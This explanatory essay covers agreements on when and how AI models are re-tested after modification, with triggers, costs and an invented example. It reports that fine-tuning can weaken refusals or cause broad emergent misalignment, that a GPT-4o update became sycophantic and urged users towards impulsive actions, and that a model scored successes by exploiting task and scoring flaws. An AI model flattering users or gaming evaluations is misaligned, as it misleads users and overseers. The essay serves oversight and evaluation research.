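# Agreeing in advance how AI models are re-evaluated after modification, and who pays

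## Why a test result belongs to one version of a model

An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold up. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own models and also let outside organisations test them, because buyers and governments have reason to doubt a company's evaluation of its own work. The outside organisation tests one version, but the company keeps changing the model afterwards, often within weeks, while the published result stays the same. In an advance agreement on re-evaluation, the two sides settle before those changes happen which changes require new tests, which tests to run, what they will cost, who will pay, and who decides if the two sides disagree.

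### The parties

Five parties have a stake in such an agreement, though usually only two of them sign it.

The developer is the company that trains the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading companies, also counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends an existing model through further training or major additions such as tool use.

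An external evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims. The field is small, and Brundage and colleagues guess that it employs a few hundred people full time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study by the British defence think tank RUSI, produced with Google's support, lists several evaluators, including METR, which measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own; and Irregular, which tests hacking skills. Some governments run institutes for the same work, and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

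A downstream modifier is a company that changes another company's model, typically by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own training service, Brundage and colleagues do not treat the host as a developer merely for providing that service, so it is unclear who should take the altered model back to an evaluator. This question will arise less often on OpenAI's platform. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, existing customers lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, though models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

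The customer buys access to the model and relies on test results it did not negotiate. The regulator may require the tests. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems for high-risk uses to put those systems through conformity assessments, and requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate the models themselves for dangerous capabilities. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources.

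### What a result describes

Hurel and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evaluation for general-purpose models, including tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon; tests of propensity, such as whether it deceives or sabotages; tests of safeguards under attack; and studies of how much the model helps a malicious person with a real task. A typical engagement combines several suites, or groups of tests on one subject. Software can run and score some suites unattended. Agentic suites take longer because the model has to work through many steps with tools. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists look for ways to get harmful behaviour out of the model, needs people throughout.

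Each of these tests measures a model together with the setup around it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to describe the tested system as a bundle of model, reasoning setting, tool access, safeguards and harness. The harness is everything around the model that lets it carry out a task, such as prompts, memory and rules for retrying. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed long sessions to keep the relevant context. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the limit in its own hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's full capability through prompts, tools or further training, and a score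 obtained with weak elicitation is only a lower bound on that capability.

A test result also depends on how the test is scored. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human would need. GPT-5.4's time horizon would have been about 13 hours on a first pass, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out successes the model had obtained by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring.

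A test result covers one snapshot, meaning a fixed, identifiable version of a model, with a particular prompt, tools, safeguards and inference settings (how the model runs, such as how long it may reason). The result also depends on the evaluator's choice of tasks, budget and scoring. Comparing two versions requires keeping the evaluator's choices the same while the developer's vary. When METR expanded its task suite and moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new set-up so that a difference in scores would reflect the models rather than changes in the test.

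Parts of one evaluation can also go out of date separately. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety worked with GPT-5 both with and without its safety mitigations. If the developer later loosens a filter, the results with mitigations will be out of date, but those without should still hold because the filter played no part in them.

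A customer's own set-up makes the system in use differ further from the one that was tested. A bank that adds its own instructions and tools to a tested model is running a system the evaluator did not test. The same model can also be used in many products with different risks. Singapore's AI safety institute reports that directors of an international network of such institutes agreed in December 2025 that evaluations need to fit a system's actual setting.

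### Kinds of modification, and who can see them

A modification here means any change made after an evaluation to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), instructions, tools, safeguards or inference settings. Modifications range from a one-line edit to months of work.

| What changes | Example | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An edit to the system prompt, the standing text placed before every conversation | Nothing, unless the company discloses the prompt |
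| Tools and harness | Web search; a new way of coordinating several copies of the model | New tools in the release notes; the wiring behind them, seldom |
| Safeguards | A looser refusal filter | Different refusals, if someone happens to test for them |
| Inference settings | Reasoning effort; faster serving software | Settings the customer controls; otherwise only what the company announces |
| Weights, slightly | A fine-tune; a small post-training refresh | At most a new snapshot name or a line in a log |
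| Weights, heavily | A new post-training run, the stage of training that shapes behaviour after the main run | Usually a launch under a new name |

OpenAI's *Changelog* for its programming interface lists four new snapshots under the single name "chat-latest" in 2026, on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. In these entries, OpenAI announces the switch and recommends a different model for production use, but doesn't explain what changed. In February OpenAI altered the software that serves GPT-5.2, which then ran about 40% faster on the same weights. In March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images, noting that quality might improve in some uses. An evaluator who tested how GPT-5.4 read images on 12 March would have described a slightly different product from the one sold under the same name two days later.

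These are the changes that a company chose to announce. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have also found providers substituting weaker or compressed models at busy times without telling anyone, and that updates during an evaluation have invalidated the results so far. Outsiders have few ways to check for such changes, though one early project, stampr-AI, looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through the public interface.

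Customers can partly protect themselves by requesting a dated snapshot instead of a model name that may later point to a different version, but snapshots are eventually withdrawn. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. Such shutdowns make re-evaluation harder, because a later result is most informative when an evaluator can rerun the old version alongside the new one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need stable access to superseded models for their work to be replicable. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, conceded in its August 2025 report on third-party assessments that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the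 original procedure, which are often hard to obtain.

### How outside testing works today

Brundage and colleagues, describing practice as of December 2025, write that evaluations almost always take place under confidential contracts that the developer and evaluator negotiate case by case, and that regulators rarely see the terms. OpenAI published some excerpts from its contracts in November 2025. One makes the terms of the agreement confidential. Another extends confidentiality to unreleased models, "including versions and snapshots thereof", and an evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything about them. These passages mention versions only to settle what an evaluator may publish. The excerpts contain no clause on re-testing after a modification or on its price, but OpenAI chose them to explain its publication rules, so the full contracts may well contain more.

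According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before a launch and often have only days for the work. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI gives its evaluators early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through development, so the model can change between the test and the launch.

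Outside evaluators do less work after a model is released. Developers frequently update their systems without giving third parties access for a new assessment, and Brundage and colleagues call the existing assessments one-off snapshots. An embedded evaluator, with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's models and processes, would be better placed to notice changes. Funding for outside evaluation comes mostly from philanthropy and the developers themselves.

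### An invented example

In this invented example, an external evaluator carries out a baseline evaluation of a developer's model, the full evaluation with which both sides will compare later versions. It has ten suites and costs $300,000: six automated suites at $5,000 each, three agentic suites at $40,000 each, and one round of expert red-teaming at $150,000. The total is at the bottom of the $300,000 to $600,000 range that Brundage and colleagues give for the lightest of their four levels of audit. They attach "very high uncertainty" to that range, and an audit covers more than test suites, so the comparison shows only that the invented price is not absurd.

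In the following quarter, the developer makes three kinds of change. Change A is a new system prompt with a looser refusal filter. Change B is a fine-tune on 5,000 customer-service dialogues. Change C is twelve weekly post-training refreshes, none of them large.

The evaluator can respond to a change with one of three types of re-evaluation. A screening re-evaluation repeats only the automated suites and costs $30,000. A targeted re-evaluation also repeats any other suites the change may affect, so adding one agentic suite brings the total to $70,000. A full re-evaluation repeats everything.

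### Two ways to fail

Suppose the contract requires a full re-evaluation after every change. If each one costs $300,000, as the baseline did, the quarter's fourteen changes would add $4.2 million in testing. Even if the developer could pay, the reports would come too late. If a full evaluation takes two weeks and the model is refreshed every week, each report would describe a version that customers no longer use. The evaluator's few specialists would also spend the quarter on one product, mostly testing changes that may have had no effect.

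Suppose the contract doesn't cover re-evaluation and the developer keeps citing the baseline. By the end of the quarter, the product has a different prompt, a looser filter and weights that the developer has adjusted thirteen times. All the evidence is now carried-over evidence, meaning results that people still rely on although they come from an earlier version. Some of it is probably still sound, but nobody has checked which part, and small modifications sometimes have large effects.

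Brundage and colleagues want a balance between reviewing every change and checking too little. They propose that each finding carry validity conditions, the circumstances in which it holds, such as the model version and safety configuration, and lapse when those conditions are no longer met. They acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. Charnock and colleagues suggest that limited, query-only access might be enough for a minor update. That seems reasonable, but the developer usually knows the most about an update and gains the most from calling it minor, which is a good reason to agree on what counts as minor before either side knows what the next update will be.

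An advance agreement therefore has five questions to answer.

- Trigger: which modifications make a re-evaluation due? Do the twelve refreshes in Change C count one by one, or does their accumulated effect count?
- Scope: which of the ten suites does the evaluator repeat after Change A, and which earlier results may stand?
- Price: can the parties fix a fee for work whose amount depends on changes that the developer has not yet planned?
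- Payer: does the bill go to the developer who made the change, to a downstream modifier, to the customers who want the assurance, or to some common fund?
- Disputes: if the developer considers Change B trivial and the evaluator does not, who decides, how quickly, and does the model stay on sale in the meantime?

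## How much a small modification can change behaviour

A contract should not assume that a small change to a model has a small effect, because that assumption fails too often. Researchers have tested it mostly on fine-tuning, which outsiders can repeat in a laboratory, although many of the models they modified kept their safety results intact. The simplest agreement would require re-testing only after large modifications. It would be cheap, but it relies on this assumption.

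### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They trained for one pass through the data (one epoch) and used Meta's recommended settings for Llama. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst score.

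| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (text) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (text) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (text) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (text) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The fine-tuned models remained competent at ordinary tasks. Their safety declined unevenly, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories.

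Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for finding and repairing such losses, includes a case close to Change B. Its developers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its accuracy on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who tested only medical knowledge would have missed the problem. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme case. After fine-tuning on question-and-answer tasks, a speech model called Kimi-Audio complied with harmful requests 53 percentage points more often on one benchmark, but lost only 5 points on a test of reasoning.

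Medical fine-tunes are usually less safe than the models they started from, but there are exceptions. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical safety, compares two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with medical versions of each. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure, though one of the gaps was only 12 failures against 8. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), three families of medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than their general-purpose originals, while the UltraMedical family was consistently safer. For the MedGemma family, the effect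 depended on the model's size.

Repairing a model also modifies it. One of the patches in *SafeTune* adjusts the weights directly, and at a carefully chosen strength it brought the medical model's refusals back up to 72.0%. In a separate run at full strength, the same kind of patch cut refusals to 13.5% and clinical accuracy to 20.7%. When a developer fixes a problem an evaluator found, the re-test therefore needs to cover more than that problem.

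### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws, the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called "emergent misalignment". The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had selected after seeing results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions it had fixed beforehand.

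Other researchers have reproduced the finding. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct and incorrect answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on the incorrect answers, but not after fine-tuning on the correct ones. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery. In a later replication, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models were fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material respectively. Their answers to prompts from outside their training subject were misaligned 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

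Schreiber and Goldstein supply the main counter-evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and separately on secure code to subtract the damage that any fine-tuning might do. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training and found that most had learned the coding task before the misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

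The paper's conclusion that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining is hard to accept as a general claim, given its own medical experiment. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the same benchmark, and stopping training early could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of the training's intended effect. Some of this is unsurprising, since the benchmark includes questions about human safety, which overlap with training to give dangerous advice.

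Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with the overlap by removing test questions from the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets with one fixed recipe and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous activities. For each behaviour they calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration the fine-tune had used up:

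shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaves in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over all the data sets and behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Ministral model also lost nearly seven points of general capability, which may account for some of its bad answers, and the Qwen model's unusual architecture may have left less of it for the fine-tuning to change. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, and results can vary between runs.

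The more useful finding for an evaluator is that a short test can miss changes in behaviour. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of zero across the models on those eight questions, but raised discrimination by 0.18.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice. The model misbehaved on innocent questions, but its handling of harmful requests hardly changed, and a standard test of whether a model can be talked into answering such requests showed no strong sign of trouble. The medical model in *SafeTune* had the opposite fault, answering harmful requests that it used to refuse. A re-test that covers only one of these failures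 can easily pass a model that has the other.

### How far this applies to ordinary modifications

Emergent misalignment matters in practice if a modest share of bad data is enough to cause it, or if harmless data can, because no developer would knowingly train on thousands of dangerous answers.

Wang and colleagues kept the data set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that were wrong. For health advice, making 25% of the answers wrong was enough to produce misalignment, while code required 75%. At 5%, the model scored zero on the misalignment test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with toxic characters had already become more active. A careful developer is unlikely to use data that is 25% wrong, but it is more plausible for a customer who uploads old support transcripts that no one has read.

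*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, tests the effect of fine-tuning on harmless but odd data. After fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of coherent responses were misaligned. The figure for scatological preferences was 4.52%. Gupta and colleagues compare these rates with the 4.01% that another team obtained by fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code. They argue that research in this field needs stronger evidence. Their own results are a reason to agree, because the rates are low and a single AI model judged the responses.

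The evidence that fine-tuning can leave behaviour largely unchanged comes mainly from control groups. GPT-4o stayed broadly aligned after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 correct answers, whichever of their subjects the answers covered. For 12 of their 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models on well-behaved answers to the same prompts, and found shifts close to zero. Their tests included help with dangerous activities, so this partly offsets the result from Qi and colleagues. But the two teams used different models and training settings, and Domingues and colleagues deliberately chose well-aligned answers, whereas those in an ordinary commercial data set may not be well aligned.

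Small changes can also help. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Rao and colleagues at first saw an equally fast recovery in their Qwen model, then noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they equalised the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They didn't test GPT-4o, so that result may hold, but a repair that seems to work after a hundred examples is worth rechecking.

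### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-documented case outside the laboratory, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an updated one on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update involved no bad data, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

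The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One was an extra reward signal, a score that steers the model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each improvement had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first statement, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

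OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch concentrated on harm by malicious users. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had teams researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable test results and launched the update.

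By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the harm quickly, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

One lesson OpenAI drew was that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and it then announced changes to its release process. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even where the only evidence is qualitative or indirect and the A/B results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

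This evidence comes from OpenAI's account of its own mistake, written within days, and OpenAI doesn't say how much more sycophantic the model became. It also doesn't report that the model became worse at refusing dangerous requests, so an earlier finding about those refusals might still have held after the update. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 and describes withdrawing only one, so most updates may well cause no visible trouble. But this one passed every numerical test that OpenAI applied, and it would probably also have passed an external evaluator's repeat of baseline tests that didn't cover sycophancy.

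### What predicts the effect

The number of training examples, one measure of a modification's size, does not track the damage done. Wang and colleagues produced both aligned and misaligned models from data sets of the same length. Qi and colleagues found that ten examples written as an attack raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%, compared with 31.8% after a full pass through the Alpaca data set. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier research in which 100 harmless examples were enough to weaken a model's safety severely.

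The number of altered weights is also a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. In many of these experiments, researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original model frozen. For a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, an adapter of rank *r* adds *r*(*d* + *k*) weights. A rank-1 adapter on a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix therefore adds 10,000 weights, less than one millionth of the total in a model with 14 billion. Wang and colleagues report that another team produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix, and Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect with both a rank-1 adapter and a much larger one.

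A new system prompt changes none of a model's weights, but OpenAI used one that Sunday night as its quickest way to limit the harm from the GPT-4o update. Sometimes the choice of prompt makes only a modest difference. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before any fine-tuning ranged from 0% to 5.5%, a variation they attribute to the different system prompts they used.

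Computing power is a better guide to how much behaviour will change, but only within a single training run. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40 and deteriorated sharply afterwards. Differences between runs also depend on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, the model showed about three quarters less misalignment than at the default rate and kept almost all of its new coding skill. Qi and colleagues likewise found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. Compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used in training, would miss these differences.

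The content of the data is the best single predictor of behaviour change in this evidence, since correct and incorrect answers to the same questions had such different results, but it is still unreliable. Alpaca and the medical consultations would pass any filter for harmful material, and subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage to GPT-4o than obviously wrong advice. A reviewer who skims the data for anything alarming is therefore likely to miss data that changes a model's behaviour.

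The effect also depends on the starting model. Using one recipe and the same 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues got almost no effect in one model and a severe one in another. They saw no clear relation to the number of parameters, but the largest model they tested had 70 billion. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning gives some indication of how well aligned its answers will be afterwards. An agreement could one day use such forecasts, but it is too early for them to replace tests. The tests themselves may need repeating on several fine-tunes made from the same data, as the National Research Council of Canada recommends in *Fine-Tuning Lowers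 Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

### What a classification by size can do

Classifying modifications by size works only for large ones. A new post-training run changes so much that neither side can say with confidence which earlier findings still hold, and both sides can identify such a run from a log without debating its effects. An agreement can therefore reasonably require that modifications above some size go straight to full re-evaluation. Size is also easy to record and fairly hard to dispute.

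These experiments establish that a modification can cause harm even if it would look negligible by any of the usual measures. They cannot show that a small modification is safe to leave untested. They also don't measure how often small modifications cause harm, because researchers chose many of the cases to provoke a problem, and none of the studies draws a random sample of the updates that developers actually make.

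A size threshold would probably let through every change in the invented example. Change A is meant to loosen a safeguard but alters no weights. Change B uses fewer dialogues than the medical fine-tune that removed a third of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals. Each refresh in Change C is minor, but OpenAI also believed its April update was minor. A $30,000 screening re-evaluation would have a good chance of catching a loss of refusals as large as the one in *SafeTune*, because an automated benchmark revealed that loss. The screening would catch a sycophantic update only if one of the six automated suites measured sycophancy.

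## What makes a re-evaluation due

If the size of a modification is a poor guide to its effect, a contract needs a different trigger, meaning a condition agreed in advance that makes a re-evaluation due. Somebody, and preferably both sides, must be able to check the trigger before the expensive tests begin. Unfortunately, the conditions that are easiest to check, such as a calendar date, have the least to do with how the model behaves. Finding out whether a fine-tune has weakened a model's refusals requires a test, which means starting the re-evaluation.

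A trigger for re-evaluation can depend on elapsed time, training compute, measured capability, a named event such as an incident, or a change in the model's access and tools. All five appear in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

### Elapsed time

A calendar trigger needs no measurement. The developer, evaluator, customer and regulator can all see when a re-evaluation is due, and the developer cannot avoid it by calling an update minor. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028.

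Anthropic set itself a shorter interval in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing severe risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment in that version to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, still has sections on the timing of Risk Reports and on external review. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers.

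A company could write its regular reports largely from old evidence, with little re-testing, so a contract that borrows Anthropic's reporting interval should also state which tests the evaluator must have rerun by each date.

The larger weakness of a calendar is that a model can change between scheduled re-evaluations. The invented developer makes fourteen changes a quarter, so an annual audit would follow 56 changes. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was in use for about five days, so even a monthly check would probably have missed it. A calendar can also require specialists to re-evaluate a model that hasn't changed. It therefore works best as a backstop that limits how old carried-over evidence can get when no other trigger has fired.

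### Training compute

The company doing the training measures compute in FLOP (floating-point operations) and can calculate the total from its own records. An evaluator has to trust the company's figure or ask to see the logs.

The best-known compute trigger for modifications comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain when a downstream modifier of a general-purpose model also becomes a "provider" with duties under the AI Act. This happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Modifiers often can't find out or estimate that figure, in which case the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model already counts as posing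 systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. Suppose the 5,000 dialogues in Change B average 1,000 tokens each and the developer trains on them three times. That makes 15 million training tokens. If the original model had the same number of parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the share is

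(6 × *P* × 15 million) / (6 × *P* × 15 trillion) = 1 / 1,000,000

The fine-tune would have to be more than 300,000 times longer to reach one third. The Commission allows a 30% error in compute estimates, which is too small to change this result.

The Commission uses the threshold to settle who has legal duties and did not design it to find damaged safeguards. It calls compute an imperfect proxy, says that few current modifications may meet the criterion, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold keeps most fine-tuning free of a provider's obligations, which is sensible if the alternative is making every small company document a frontier model. The threshold would be a very bad trigger for re-testing, but contract drafters may copy it because it is a ready-made number with official backing.

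It also leaves a gap in responsibility. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's reading of the guidelines, concludes that below the threshold the original provider implicitly stays responsible for compliance, even for modifications it did not make. The exception is when the modifier sells the modified model under its own name or trademark. One reason the Commission gives for the threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. That suggests it can foresee the effect of a small one, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of refusals after the small medical fine-tune in *SafeTune*. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, gives an example much like Change B, a customer-facing chatbot with modest fine-tuning, and places it well below the one-third threshold.

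If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the European Commission would decide case by case who counts as the modifier. It says control over the weights may be an important factor.

The one-third figure dates from July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two conflicting 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject and doesn't mention the figure, so anyone who uses the figure in a contract should check that it still applies.

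A new system prompt, a looser filter or a new tool requires no training, so none of them would trigger a re-evaluation under a threshold based on training compute, whatever number the parties choose.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger makes a re-evaluation due when the model passes an agreed score. Capability is closer to what the parties care about than a date or a compute total, but somebody has to test the model to measure it. In practice, the parties use a cheap test to decide whether to pay for an expensive one.

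The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) asks signatories to define risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and they leave a safety margin, partly to allow for weak elicitation. An evaluator and a developer could do the same on a smaller scale, for instance by agreeing to rerun the agentic hacking suites whenever the score on an automated one rises by a set amount.

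The developer usually runs these cheap tests and sees the scores first. An evaluator who relies on this trigger should therefore have a right to all the scores, including those below the threshold.

Capability triggers fire only when a model gets better at something dangerous, so they also miss a fine-tune that removes refusals but leaves abilities much as they were, as in *SafeTune*. The agreed scores therefore need to cover what the model refuses to do as well as what it is able to do.

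### Incidents and other events

Some triggers depend on an event. Samwald and colleagues set deadlines for telling the EU's AI Office about a serious incident that involves a signatory's model: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the signatory learns of its model's involvement.

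These deadlines are for reporting. A serious incident is also grounds for reassessing the model, but the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for that. A contract can specify a number of days instead.

The developer often hears about an incident before the evaluator does. Signatories to the Code must also review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and must tell users and downstream modifiers how to report problems. An event trigger still misses harm that goes unnoticed or isn't traced to the model, and it always comes after the harm. Counting near misses, as the Code does, helps a little with both problems.

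Event triggers have the advantage of covering cases where the developer has changed nothing. Under the Code, they include an incident involving a similar model, even one belonging to another company, and a marked improvement in testing methods. For example, after Britain's AI Security Institute found that a larger token budget raised scores in its hacking exercises, older results from smaller budgets became less informative, even though the models had not changed.

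A contract can also make every release a trigger for re-evaluation. A release is much easier to define than an incident, and this kind of contract is simple to write and almost impossible to game. OpenAI moved towards this position after the GPT-4o update, when it concluded that no launch is small. With weekly releases, however, re-evaluation becomes expensive unless each test is light.

### Access and tools

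A model can do more harm once it is given new tools, even if its weights stay the same. For example, letting a model that could only answer questions run code and send email uses no training compute, and the model may score exactly as before on a test that gives it no tools. In the Code, tools and computing power are examples of "affordances", meaning what a model's setting allows it to do. Wider access can have the same effect, for instance when a developer gives the general public access to a model that only vetted researchers could use before.

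To apply this trigger, the parties need a list of the model's tools, permissions, user groups and computing power per answer. The developer can compare the list with the current product in minutes, but outsiders can check only part of it, mainly the tools the company advertises. Completely retraining the model would not set off the trigger if the tools and users stayed the same.

### How the EU Code combines them

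Samwald and colleagues use frequent, cheap tests to decide when expensive ones are necessary. The rules cover only systemic risks from general-purpose models that pose them. Signatories must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, such as risks to public mental health. The AI Office would not be concerned with a fine-tune that makes a chatbot worse at explaining refunds, even though the change might matter a lot to customers.

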